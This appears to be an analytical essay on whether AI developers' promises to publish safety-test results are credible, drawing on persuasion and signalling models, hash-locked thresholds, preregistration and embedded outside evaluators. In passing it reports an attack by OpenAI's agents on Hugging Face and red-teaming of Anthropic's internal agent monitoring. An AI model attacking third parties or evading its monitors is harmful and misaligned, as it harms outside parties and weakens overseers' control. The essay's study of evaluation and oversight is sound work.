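The example treats the payoffs as fixed, which hides two difficulties. The first is that staying unbound may not remain worth 0. Once observers notice that careful developers volunteer, they will think less of developers that don't. If this pushes the value of staying unbound below −7.5, the careless developer will volunteer too, because its expected loss from volunteering is only 7.5. Strong public pressure to make such promises could therefore stop observers from using them to tell careful developers from careless ones.

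The other difficulty is explaining where the loss of 15 comes from. If volunteering has already convinced observers that a developer is careful, one failed test shouldn't change their minds, because careful developers fail a fifth of the time. The loss must come from something else. A failure might delay the release, lose the developer a contract, or show buyers that this particular model is flawed. If nobody acts differently after a bad result, a promise to publish will be a weak signal.

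### Binding oneself only where success is likely

Critics can object that a developer will commit to publishing results only in areas where it expects to do well. A company with strong safeguards against cyberattacks and weak ones against biological misuse could promise to publish its cyber results and promise nothing about biology. Its published results would then make its safeguards look stronger overall than they are.

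The reply is that a signal is supposed to work this way. The company knows more than observers do about its safeguards, and it reveals some of what it knows by committing to publish its cyber results. Observers should think better of its cyber safeguards, but not of its biology safeguards. They may even think worse of the latter, since a missing promise is easier to notice than a missing result. They still can't be sure why the company made no promise about biology, since the tests may be expensive or its lawyers may object to publishing anything on the subject.

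This reply holds only if the company's confidence comes from general knowledge of its own work, rather than from having already run the test. Suppose the careless developer privately tries ten independent tests, each with a 30% chance of a pass. It has a 97% chance of passing at least one ($1 - 0.7^{10}$). It can then announce a "commitment" to publish that one and, if the result repeats, collect 10 instead of expecting to lose 7.5. This is ordinary selection, but outsiders can't tell it from a real commitment.

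To rule this out, the promise has to cover tests that the developer can't have already run. An outside evaluator could keep the questions secret until the official run. The developer could also commit to testing models it hasn't trained yet. A longer promise also increases the expected loss from bluffing. Over three future models, at the original payoffs, the careful developer expects to gain 15 and the careless one to lose 22.5. None of this helps if the test is easy. If careless developers passed it 90% of the time, they would expect to gain 7.5 each time they volunteered.

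## The view that commitment serves whoever chooses the tests

A developer that promises to publish its results usually also chooses the tests. The third view is that this choice matters more than the promise. A developer can fully keep its promise, and have everyone believe it, yet leave observers no better off than if it had run no tests.

### What a developer can convey with words alone

The baseline for judging what commitment adds is a developer that makes no commitment and has no evidence that anyone can check. It knows how safe its system is and can claim anything about that safety without penalty. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

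Suppose the developer wants approval whether its system is good or bad. If observers approved every system whose developer called it safe, every developer would call its system safe, and the word would carry no information. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point about a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. Observers should therefore ignore developers' claims of safety and decide based on what they already believed.

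Words can convey some information when the sender and receiver want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) show in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, observers want an accurate estimate, and the developer wants their estimate to be 5 points too high. The developer can't credibly report an exact score, because it would add 5 and observers would know to subtract 5. But it can credibly say "low" (0 to 13), "medium" (13 to 47) or "high" (47 to 100), which observers will read as about 7, 30 and 73.

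A developer with a score of 40 wants observers to believe it is 45. If it reports "medium", they estimate 30, and if it reports "high", they estimate 73. Since 30 is closer to 45, the developer does better by truthfully reporting "medium". The ranges have to be this wide so that exaggerating would raise the estimate too far above the one the developer wants. If the developer wanted an estimate 25 or more points too high, no message would convey anything about its score.

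A company seeking permission to release a product is usually closer to the first case, since it wants a yes whatever the truth is.

### Committing to a test that half of the bad systems pass

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who publicly chooses a test before anyone knows the result and must then report the result truthfully. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct and a judge decides whether to convict.

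*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) uses a version with rounder numbers, which also fits AI systems. In it, one system in three is good. Approving a bad system and rejecting a good one are equally bad mistakes, so observers approve a system if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, and without a test they reject every system.

The developer could choose a perfect test, and observers would then approve its system a third of the time. It can do better with a worse test. Suppose every good system passes, and so does a share $x$ of the bad ones. After a pass, observers should believe

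$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\frac13}{\frac13 + \frac23 x} = \frac{1}{1+2x}$$

This is at least $\frac12$ when $x$ is at most $\frac12$. The developer therefore chooses a test that exactly half of the bad systems pass and wins approval with probability $\frac13 + \frac23 \times \frac12 = \frac23$.

| Bad systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Chance of approval | Observers' decisions that are correct |
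|---|---|---|---|
| all | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| three quarters | 40% | 0% | 67% |
| half | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| a quarter | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| none | 100% | 33% | 100% |

(At exactly 50% observers are indifferent, and the model assumes that they then approve. The developer could make sure of it by choosing a test that 49% of bad systems pass.)

No other test gets the developer approved more often. If observers reason correctly, their beliefs after the possible results must average to the 1/3 they started with. Approval requires a belief of at least 1/2, so if approval came more than two thirds of the time, the average would exceed 1/3 even if every other result convinced observers that the system was bad. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example, where 30% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can win up to 60% of cases by the same reasoning, even though the judge knows exactly what the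 prosecutor is doing.

### Why observers aren't fooled and still gain nothing

Suppose there are thirty systems, ten good and twenty bad. All ten good systems and ten of the bad ones pass the developer's test. Observers who approve the twenty that pass and reject the other ten make twenty correct decisions. They would also have made twenty correct decisions by rejecting all thirty without looking at any results.

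Observers know how many bad systems pass, and their belief after a pass is correct, so nobody has deceived them. The test identifies ten bad systems for certain, but observers would have rejected those anyway, and among the systems that pass they would do just as well deciding at random. The developer gets the whole benefit, since its chance of approval rises from zero to two thirds.

The developer also has no reason to test further. After a pass, a more precise test could only make it lose the approval, and after a failure, everyone already knows the system is bad. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this holds in general for a sender's best test.

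This argument assumes that the developer can't revise its report after seeing the result. If it could call a failure a pass, it always would, and observers would go back to rejecting everything. The conclusion also depends on what the developer stands to gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender will choose full disclosure if its payoff rises faster and faster as observers grow more confident. A company whose customers pay a large premium for near certainty would therefore want the perfect test. The blunt test is attractive when the observer makes a yes-or-no decision and the confidence needed for a yes is attainable.

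### When a promise tells observers less than no promise

Fréchette and colleagues compare this outcome with what happens when the sender can't commit. If observers approve every good system and half of the bad ones, informativeness (the correlation between the truth and the observer's decision) is

$$\frac{\frac13 \times \frac13}{\sqrt{\frac13 \times \frac23 \times \frac23 \times \frac13}} = \frac12$$

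Their model gives these values:

| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender can say anything | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sender can withhold evidence but not fake it | 1 | 0.5 |

Commitment helps in the top row, because words alone convey nothing there. It halves informativeness in the bottom row, where unraveling would otherwise have revealed the truth every time.

A developer that can bind itself avoids unraveling by promising to publish nothing if its system is good and to reveal a bad system only half the time. Silence then comes equally often from good and bad systems, so observers who see nothing published put the chance of a good system at 1/2 and approve. The promise works because silence was suspicious only as long as developers were free to publish good news.

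No real developer would promise to hide its good results, but it can get the same outcome without that promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this holds when a sender publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private, and can withhold the result but not fake it. Kamenica (2019) repeats the equivalence in a review of the field. Observers are suspicious of withheld results, which forces the developer to publish whatever it has, so it protects itself by limiting what the test can reveal. It doesn't need to promise to publish either, as long as observers know which test it ran.

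The bottom row deserves some caution. Fréchette and colleagues say that the contrast depends on having only two kinds of system and two possible decisions, and may fail in richer settings. The value of 1 also depends on the assumptions behind unraveling. Without commitment, a developer that can pick its best result from fifty unannounced tests may also tell observers nothing. Observers who take such results at face value would approve all thirty systems and be right about ten, compared with twenty under the blunt test. Commitment therefore reduces information only where unraveling would otherwise have worked.

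### Easy tests and convenient thresholds

An AI developer can produce the blunt test from an ordinary evaluation. Suppose every safe model scores above 80, and unsafe models are spread evenly between 40 and 80. The developer commits to reporting whether its model scored above 60. All safe models and half of the unsafe ones pass, which gives exactly the test in the example. The report is true, but the evaluation could have separated the two groups perfectly, and the developer removed that information by choosing a low bar and reporting only a pass or a fail.

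Companies choose their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds, levels of ability that would call for new safeguards, among the features they share.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers an unusually concrete case. For loss of control, its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model with a rate of 49% would have met it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If so, then even a much stricter threshold would have told observers little about that risk.

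The same framework set a stricter-looking limit for biology and chemistry, where models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Its strictness depends on the queries, which came from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, so outsiders can't easily tell how hard the limit is to meet.

None of this shows that xAI picked its thresholds because they were easy to meet. The company said that sound, realistic evaluations were hard to build and that it planned to add more thresholds. The thresholds were also criteria for deployment, not promises to publish scores, and xAI reserved the right to change its list of benchmarks. But outside observers can't tell whether a company chose a weak test for lack of a better one or because it expected to pass.

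Dropping the number doesn't solve the problem, because an outsider could at least check a threshold of 1 in 2. The section on accepting risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions thresholds but gives no figures, and it says that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment".

### Whether an easy test gives the developer away

Defenders of commitment can point out that Kamenica and Gentzkow's basic model assumes the developer knows no more than observers do when it chooses the test, while real developers often know much more.

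A developer that already knows its system is good would be as sure to pass a perfect test as the blunt one, and passing the perfect test would raise observers' belief to 100% rather than 50%, so it loses nothing by choosing the harder test. If developers with good systems do this, observers can infer that a developer that chooses an easy test has something to hide. The unraveling argument then applies to the choice of tests as well as to results.

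This answer holds, but only if observers know that a harder test was available and how hard each test is. They rarely know how hard a test is if the developer built it. Good systems must also pass the hard test reliably. If a fifth of them fail it, a confident developer whose only aim is approval still has a reason to prefer the easy one.

### Letting someone else choose

The obvious remedy is to let observers choose the test instead of the developer. If testing cost nothing, they would choose a perfect test and make every decision correctly.

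Observers can get most of that benefit without designing a test, by committing to a standard of their own. If observers in the example announce that they will approve only when they are at least 90% sure a system is good, the developer's best test is one that about 6% of bad systems pass. Observers then approve 37% of systems, and 96% of their decisions are correct. If they were willing to approve at 40%, the developer would choose a test that three quarters of bad systems pass, so observers who are more eager to approve get worse evidence. Observers also have to keep to the standard they announced, which is hard when a system has a 60% chance of being good and approving it seems better than rejecting it.

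In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) ask who should hold the power to commit when a company pays to gather evidence bit by bit. Their main application is drug approval. In the early 20th century, American drug companies could largely decide when to market a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained real power over approval only in 1938, after a toxic solvent in one medicine killed some 106 people, and Congress strengthened that power in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. The modern FDA can be seen as committing to an approval standard before research starts.

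Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is free and delay is harmless, company control never causes good products to be rejected, but too many bad ones are approved. An evaluator that commits to a standard gets full information and makes neither mistake. When research costs money or delay does harm, the ranking of company control and evaluator commitment largely reverses. The evaluator doesn't pay for the research or share the company's gain from approval, so it asks for too much research, and the company abandons some good products too early. Such an evaluator does best to commit to a more lenient standard than it would apply if it decided as the results came in.

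Running an existing benchmark is cheap compared with training a model, so it is close to the case where observers should set the standard. A study in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help takes much more time and money, so a demanding standard could discourage developers from starting one. Henry and Ottaviani's comparison also counts only the payoffs of the company and the evaluator. If a bad system could harm many people whom the evaluator doesn't represent, there is more reason for a strict standard than their ranking suggests.

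An outside tester won't necessarily choose better tests, because it may depend on the developers for its income. *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024) models an intermediary that controls the tests and sells its services to the party that wants to persuade. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) finds that a monopoly tester that can offer only one test, and wants as many customers as possible, will offer the least informative test available. A more informative test would drive away customers who expect to do badly.

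In the extreme case, developers pay for a test that reveals nothing. Suppose safety scores run from 1 to 10 and observers assume that any developer that refuses the test has a 1. They treat a developer that takes the worthless test as average, a 5.5, so the tester can charge each developer the equivalent of the 4.5-point difference. An outside party should therefore choose the tests only if its income doesn't depend on how many developers sign up, for example if it is funded by a government or an industry-wide levy.

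Testers also need to guard against developers that prepare for the test. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), Perez-Richet and Skreta showed that when a candidate can spend resources to falsify what goes into a test, the pass mark should be higher than the level the tester requires. The paper also describes Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier finding that a tester does better by letting the candidate make its claims first and then choosing at random which evidence to demand. An evaluator with time for one long study could hear a developer's claims about biology, cybersecurity and deception, then pick one at random to examine.

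Choosing tests for a developer is harder when outsiders don't know which tests it can run. In the example, a developer with a perfect test wins approval half as often as one with the blunt test, so it would rather pretend to have only the blunt test. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) finds that the observer's best reply is to guarantee a fixed chance of approval to any sender that can produce good enough evidence, while approving only on results that meet a minimum standard. The sender then gains nothing by hiding its better tests, and observers benefit from them. A regulator could hardly promise to approve a fixed share of risky AI systems, though, so it would do better to find out for itself which tests exist.

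### Raw scores and known error rates

Requiring developers to publish raw scores is much easier than transferring control of the tests. In the example with a bar at 60, raw scores would let observers tell every safe model from every unsafe one, because the test separates the models and only the reporting hides the difference. Raw scores add nothing if the test is so easy that safe and unsafe models alike score 97%. A developer that must publish raw scores can also switch to a test that distinguishes models less well, leaving observers no better informed than before, so a rule about scores also needs a rule about tests.

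The other reply is to publish each test's error rates, meaning how often unsafe systems pass and safe ones fail. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model this would change nothing, since observers already know the error rates and still gain nothing. Real observers often don't know them. If they believe that a tenth of unsafe systems pass when half do, a pass will make them 83% confident that a system is safe, when they should be 50% confident. Worse, they would also approve a system that passed a test that three quarters of unsafe systems pass, so the developer could use that test instead.

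Publishing the error rates would end that mistake and force developers to use a test at least as good as the blunt one in the example. It could push them further by making easy tests recognisable, so that choosing one looks like an admission. Testers could estimate the rates by running an evaluation on models they had deliberately trained to be unsafe. The accuracy of the estimates will depend on how closely those models resemble the ones people worry about.

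Observers can learn something about a test's quality even without error rates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on benchmarks to show compliance should disclose how hard the questions are, whether anyone has checked for leaks into training data, and when the benchmark was last substantially updated. They could do this without releasing the live questions. The paper calls transparency a weak instrument but a necessary first step, because it lets rivals, academics and regulators challenge a test that has become too easy.

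## The view that a commitment is worth only what enforces it

A developer that has promised to publish whatever its tests show will sometimes regret the promise. Models in which commitment works perfectly assume that it publishes anyway. The fourth view drops this assumption and concerns how likely the developer is to keep its word and what would make it do so.

### Putting a number on the doubt

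Fréchette and colleagues model every degree of commitment from none to full. The sender first announces a rule for choosing a message based on the truth. With probability ρ, that rule produces the message. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and sends whatever message it likes. Observers know the rule and ρ, but they can't tell whether the rule produced the message they see.

The model's ρ, called commitment power, can be read in two ways. It can be the chance that the sender gets no opportunity to revise its report. At an AI company, this might be the chance that the safety team wins the argument over what goes into the system card. It can also be the chance that the sender is the kind that wouldn't revise its report even if it could, in which case ρ is the share of developers that keep their promises.

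Take the earlier example, in which one system in three is good and observers approve when they are at least 50% sure. Suppose the developer can report anything when it revises, so it always reports a pass. If its announced rule passes every good system and a share $x$ of the bad ones, a bad system passes with probability $\rho x + (1-\rho)$, and observers who see a pass should believe

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2\,[\rho x + (1-\rho)]}$$

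This reaches ½ only if the bracket is at most ½, which requires $x \le 1 - \frac{1}{2\rho}$. With full commitment, the developer can pass half of the bad systems. At ρ = 0.8, it has to announce a stricter rule that passes only 3/8 of them. Observers expect cheating to let through 20% of bad systems and the announced rule to let through another 0.8 × 3/8 = 30%, so half pass in total, the same share as with full commitment.

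| Commitment power (ρ) | Bad systems the announced rule passes | Bad systems that pass in total | Belief after a pass | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 17% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 45% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 38% | 0% |

When ρ is below ½, the developer has no stricter rule left to offer. At ρ = 0.4, even if it promises complete honesty, a pass raises observers' belief only from 33% to about 45%, which is too little to change what anyone does.

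The threshold depends on how far observers are from approving. If $\mu$ is their starting belief and $q$ the belief they need, it is

$$\rho^* = \frac{q-\mu}{q(1-\mu)}$$

Enforcement matters more when observers are more cautious. Observers who start at 45% confidence and need 50% to act can rely on a promise that the developer keeps only 18% of the time. A regulator that starts at 33% and needs 90% can rely on the promise only if the developer keeps it at least 94% of the time.

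In this example, enforcement benefits only the developer. Observers make the right decision two thirds of the time in every row of the table, because the developer uses any credibility it gains to pass more bad systems. Observers therefore have little reason to demand enforcement of a weak test. Enforcement can help them if someone else chooses the test. With a perfect test, they would be right 67% of the time at ρ = 0.5, 87% at 0.8 and 100% at full commitment.

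When the developer can hide evidence but can't fake it, commitment still hurts observers, but only once it is fairly strong. Fréchette and colleagues find that all the evidence comes out as long as ρ, the strength of the commitment, is below 2/3. At ρ = 0.8, the developer's promise to withhold some evidence is credible enough to protect some bad systems, and observers are right 73% of the time.

### Why a doubtful sender may offer a harder test

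*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the same kind of doubt with more than two possible decisions. In its example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With some probability, the bank is independent and reports what the announced method shows. Otherwise, the head of state picks the message. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and a small one (1) in between.

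If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a report that is right three quarters of the time. The firm invests 2 after good news and still invests 1 after bad news, for an average of 1.5. Its expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report.

Now suppose the bank is independent only two thirds of the time. The same report no longer works, because good news would make the firm only 62.5% confident. The leader therefore commissions a fully revealing report. Allowing for interference, good news then makes the firm exactly 75% confident, and bad news is always true. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's profit rises to 0.33. The firm does better with a less trustworthy bank because the leader has to compensate with a more informative report.

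If the bank's independence falls even slightly below two thirds, no report can persuade the firm to make the large investment. The leader then does best by revealing nothing, and investment drops abruptly from 1.33 to 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the sender can gain from persuasion, such a collapse is possible at some starting belief and some level of credibility, though it almost never happens at full credibility. A developer with an excellent record can probably survive one broken promise, but the same lapse might end all the influence of a developer that observers only just believe.

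An AI developer under suspicion should therefore want tougher tests than a trusted one. This assumes that observers have a realistic idea of how often developers interfere, and that tougher tests exist.

### When outsiders can only count the reports

Outsiders usually can't see how a sender turns results into reports, but they can often see how many reports of each kind it issues. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask what a sender can credibly promise if observers would notice cheating only when it changes those totals.

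In their first example, a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are good. The dealer promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. A car that passes is then 50% likely to be good, which is just enough for buyers. But an unsold good car is worth something to the dealer and an unsold bad car is worth nothing, so the dealer does better by failing all 30 good cars and passing 60 bad ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes and 40 failures, but they can work out that the dealer would do this, so no car sells.

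The second example has the same numbers, but the sender is a school and students replace the cars. The school would rather place an able student than a weak one, so it gains nothing from swapping them, and employers can trust its grades. Lin and Liu show more generally that a sender who cares only about what observers decide, not about which cases they approve, can credibly promise any rule if the totals are public.

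An AI developer may have a motive to swap, as the dealer does. If the models that earn the most are also the hardest to make safe, the developer gains by passing those and failing safer, less profitable ones. A developer that only wanted approval would have no such motive. Counting also needs many reports, and a developer may release only a few major models a year. If its announced rule passes two thirds of its systems, honest reporting would produce three passes in a row 30% of the time. The totals would look clearly wrong only after about ten straight passes, which honest reporting would produce less than 2% of the time.

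### When reputation can do the work

A developer that expects to publish many more reports has a reason to be honest now. In the simplest version of the argument, each future release is worth the 67% chance of approval that a credible developer gets, and cheating on one failed test gains one approval. If outsiders always find out and never believe the developer again, cheating stops being worthwhile once it expects two more releases of equal importance. If they find out only one time in ten, it must expect more than fifteen. Reputation also does little to restrain a developer on a release that it thinks will decide the race, because it expects later releases to matter much less.

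How well this works depends on what outsiders learn afterwards. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a patient sender that faces a series of one-off observers. The sender can do as well as a fully committed one if and only if observers can monitor its past reports perfectly and its best rule never leaves the message to chance.

The second condition matters in practice. Suppose a developer promises to pass half of the bad systems at random. When a system it passed turns out to be bad, nobody can tell whether the developer cheated or the random draw passed it, so observers have to punish honest developers some of the time. A rule that passes every system with a score above 60 doesn't have this problem, because anyone who later learns the score can check whether the developer followed the rule.

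The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* adds that observers can avoid this waste if the public record contains only coarse summary statistics, like the average ratings on a shopping site. Reputation can then support, without waste, any rule that the sender prefers to unenforced talk. Someone still has to compile the record, and it shouldn't be the sender.

Outsiders may never learn whether an approved AI model was safe, since a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused leaves no trace. *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* shows that repeated interaction can partly restore commitment even then, because it limits how far the sender can change the proportions of its messages. This check relies on counting messages, as Lin and Liu's does, and is also weak when there are few reports.

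Observers can also keep trusting a sender that hasn't earned it. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), observers at first accept the sender's announced rule but may come to doubt it. If the action the sender wants them to take doesn't reveal the truth, they never stop accepting the rule. By this logic, a developer could keep its good reputation for years because approving its models never exposed a mistake.

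### Locking a threshold with a hash

Several proposals try to make commitments easier to check. The cheapest uses a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. PRML, an open-source format for AI evaluations, uses it like this:

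1. The developer writes down the test, the metric, the threshold and other settings in a short file with nine fields.
2. Software puts the file into a standard layout, so that the same content always produces the same string, and computes its hash with the SHA-256 function.
3. An independent timestamping authority signs the hash together with the date. The developer can also enter it in a public log.
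4. The developer runs the test.
5. It publishes the file alongside the result. Anyone can recompute the hash, compare it with the timestamped one, and check the result against the threshold.

Suppose a developer reports that its model "passed at 85%". With a valid receipt, readers know that the 85% bar existed in that form on the date of the timestamp. The developer could also keep the bar and the name of the test secret until the end, which helps if advance notice would let someone prepare for the test. (For secrecy it should add some random characters to the file. Otherwise an outsider who can guess everything except the threshold could hash all hundred possible values and see which one matches.)

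The receipt shows when the file was locked, but not when the test was run. A developer could run the test on Monday, lock a threshold that fits the result on Tuesday and announce the result on Wednesday. PRML can't yet tie a commitment to evidence from the run that follows it, which PRML's developer calls the main remaining technical gap.

A hash also can't show that there were no other runs or hashes. A developer could hash ten files with thresholds from 50% to 95%, run the test, and reveal only the file with the highest threshold its model met. Or it could reveal nothing, since a hash stops a developer from changing what it wrote but doesn't force it to publish.

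A public register would lead observers to count a developer's unopened files against it, just as a public list of tests leads them to count missing scores against it. This would work only if the developer had to lock its files under its own name.

Dai and colleagues show that how much hidden runs matter after a developer publishes its main test depends on the decision observers face. When observers can only approve or reject, there is an equilibrium in which hidden runs do no harm, because the developer gains nothing from further tests. In their main example, the observer has three responses, which for an AI system might be refusal, limited release and full release. Suppose the public test leaves observers 50% confident that the system is good, which is enough for limited release. The developer can then privately run a decisive test and publish the result only if it shows the system is good,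 which would secure full release.

Dai and colleagues also describe a solution for cases where observers know the maximum number of extra tests. The sender runs that many and publishes all of them, filling any unused places with tests that reveal nothing. An evaluator could set a known maximum for AI developers by allowing each exactly ten attempts at a private test. Readers who saw ten results would know that none had been left out.

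PRML has working versions in four programming languages, and the UK AI Security Institute lists an adapter for it in the extensions catalogue of Inspect, the institute's testing software. As of late August 2026, PRML had no outside funding or paying users. Its developer will stop expanding it unless, by February 2027, someone requires a receipt before accepting an evaluation, a software framework builds it in, or a customer pays for it. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A hash adds little for clients who trust the firm, but more for outsiders who never see the plan.

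### Preregistering an evaluation

A hash covers only a few settings. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register a complete plan beforehand, as many psychologists and the sponsors of clinical trials do. They complain that recent system cards contain very little about why the developer chose the benchmarks it reported.

The protocol has six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the finished project. The first three produce a plan that states what the evaluation is for, which methods it will use and why, how the team will analyse the data, and how much time and money it needs. After submitting the plan to a repository that records the date, the team collects and analyses the data, writes a final report, and explains every departure from the plan.

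The plan is "not carved in stone", so the team can adjust it after pilot tests and refine the analysis when the data look odd. This flexibility is sensible for a young field where tests often break, but it means preregistration works differently from a binding promise. A developer that swaps one metric for another breaks no rule if it discloses the change. The protocol makes the change visible, provided somebody compares the report with the plan.

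If readers can see that a metric changed after the data came in, and trust the result less, the developer gains less by changing it. But the protocol has no penalty of its own, so it relies on that reaction. It also lets the team decide how and where to communicate its results in the last phase, when it already knows them, according to the protocol's website, *PREP-Eval v1.0*. The next step asks the team to submit the final report, but a team that stops before then faces no penalty. A missing report is at least easier to notice than a missing test, because the registered plan is public.

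The protocol is at version 1.0, and its authors list the paper as under review. They apply it to six example cases, including a customer-service agent and a choice between two face-recognition systems. They say it is most useful to small and medium-sized teams, which may not have procedures of their own, although frontier developers could use it too. Two of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, but nothing suggests that the Commission requires the protocol. Preregistration of any kind seems to be very rare in AI. The documentation format that Reuel and colleagues built has a field for it, which was empty for practically all of the 635 benchmarks.

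### Letting someone else publish

A developer can't revise a report that it doesn't control. It could give the model to an outside evaluator a week before launch and agree that the evaluator will publish the results on launch day, whatever they are. In Lipnowski and colleagues' terms, this replaces the leader's central bank with a more independent one.

An outside evaluator's independence depends on the wording of its agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent cases. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could publish without their approval, but it noted that some supporting context had been removed from the report without each omission being marked publicly. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated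 the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, the agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The evaluators reported how significant the redactions were.

Even if an outside evaluator publishes the results, the developer can still choose when to invite the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. A developer would lose that choice if it signed an agreement covering its next several models before they existed.

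### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues go further and propose *embedded assessments*, in which outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Such an evaluator might see the test logs and so could check whether a list of tests was complete, which no hash or registered plan can do. Their paper focuses on how companies control and monitor the AI agents they use internally, but they recommend extending such assessments to other areas.

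It sets out four options for telling the public about an assessment:

- nothing at all
- a statement that it took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates
- a summary of the findings, the access that evaluators had and the main limitations
- a detailed report with methods, evidence and unresolved questions.

Either kind of report could include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the purpose and dates are still published. Charnock and colleagues see this as a way to attract reluctant developers, but one that reduces disclosure to a bare statement. They may be underrating the clause. Readers learn nothing about the findings from a bare statement if the developer always publishes only that. But when a developer uses a right to block the findings, readers know that a report exists and that the developer didn't want them to see it. Silence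 should count most heavily against the developer in this case. The inference is weaker if developers often block reports for security reasons, and it fails if readers take the statement as a seal of approval, which Charnock and colleagues consider a real danger.

They recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would see it first and could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which the developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could be read broadly enough to cover evidence that a product is unsafe. The evaluator's statement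 about redactions is therefore the more important safeguard, because readers can learn from it when to be suspicious without seeing the redacted material.

An evaluator can have full control over its report and still not have seen enough to write a good one. The two embedded assessments of AI developers' internal systems so far were both small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI working on the Hugging Face case. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

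Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has endorsed the idea on condition that evaluators keep full editorial control, manage their conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on what they find. Charnock and colleagues would add cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a company it has assessed, as in banking supervision, though they admit this could make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. Some laws require outside audits, but the two companies' promises to host embedded evaluators are voluntary, so for now breaking them would mainly damage the companies' reputations.

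## Do observers discount missing and hand-picked results?

If readers correctly discounted missing and hand-picked results, an AI developer would gain little by hiding or hand-picking results, and readers would have less need for an advance promise to publish. Economists have mostly studied this in laboratory experiments. They give one subject some evidence, let that subject decide what to show a second subject, and ask the second subject to interpret it.

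### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling with a game. A computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for more accurate ones. Subjects played 45 rounds with randomly chosen partners. If unraveling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would read silence as a 1.

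These are the shares of senders who reported each number at Harvard Business School and New York University (NYU), in sessions without feedback between rounds:

| Secret number | Harvard | NYU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% |

The numbers that Harvard senders hid averaged 1.80, and receivers' guesses averaged 2.28. With no information, the best guess would have been 3, so receivers treated silence as bad news but lowered their guesses by only about 60% as much as they should have. At NYU, the hidden numbers averaged 1.63 and the guesses 2.08, so receivers made about two thirds of the full correction.

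That shortfall was enough to stop the unraveling. Receivers guessed 2.24 on average when a Harvard sender reported a 2, and 2.28 when the sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 gained nothing by reporting it. Senders seem to have understood this, because their stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether receivers had other reasons to guess high. Risk aversion could explain very little of the high guessing, since in one treatment it would have raised the best guess only from about 1.62 to 1.67. Kindness towards the sender doesn't fit either. When 26 NYU subjects guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake, their guesses rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that many receivers weren't suspicious enough.

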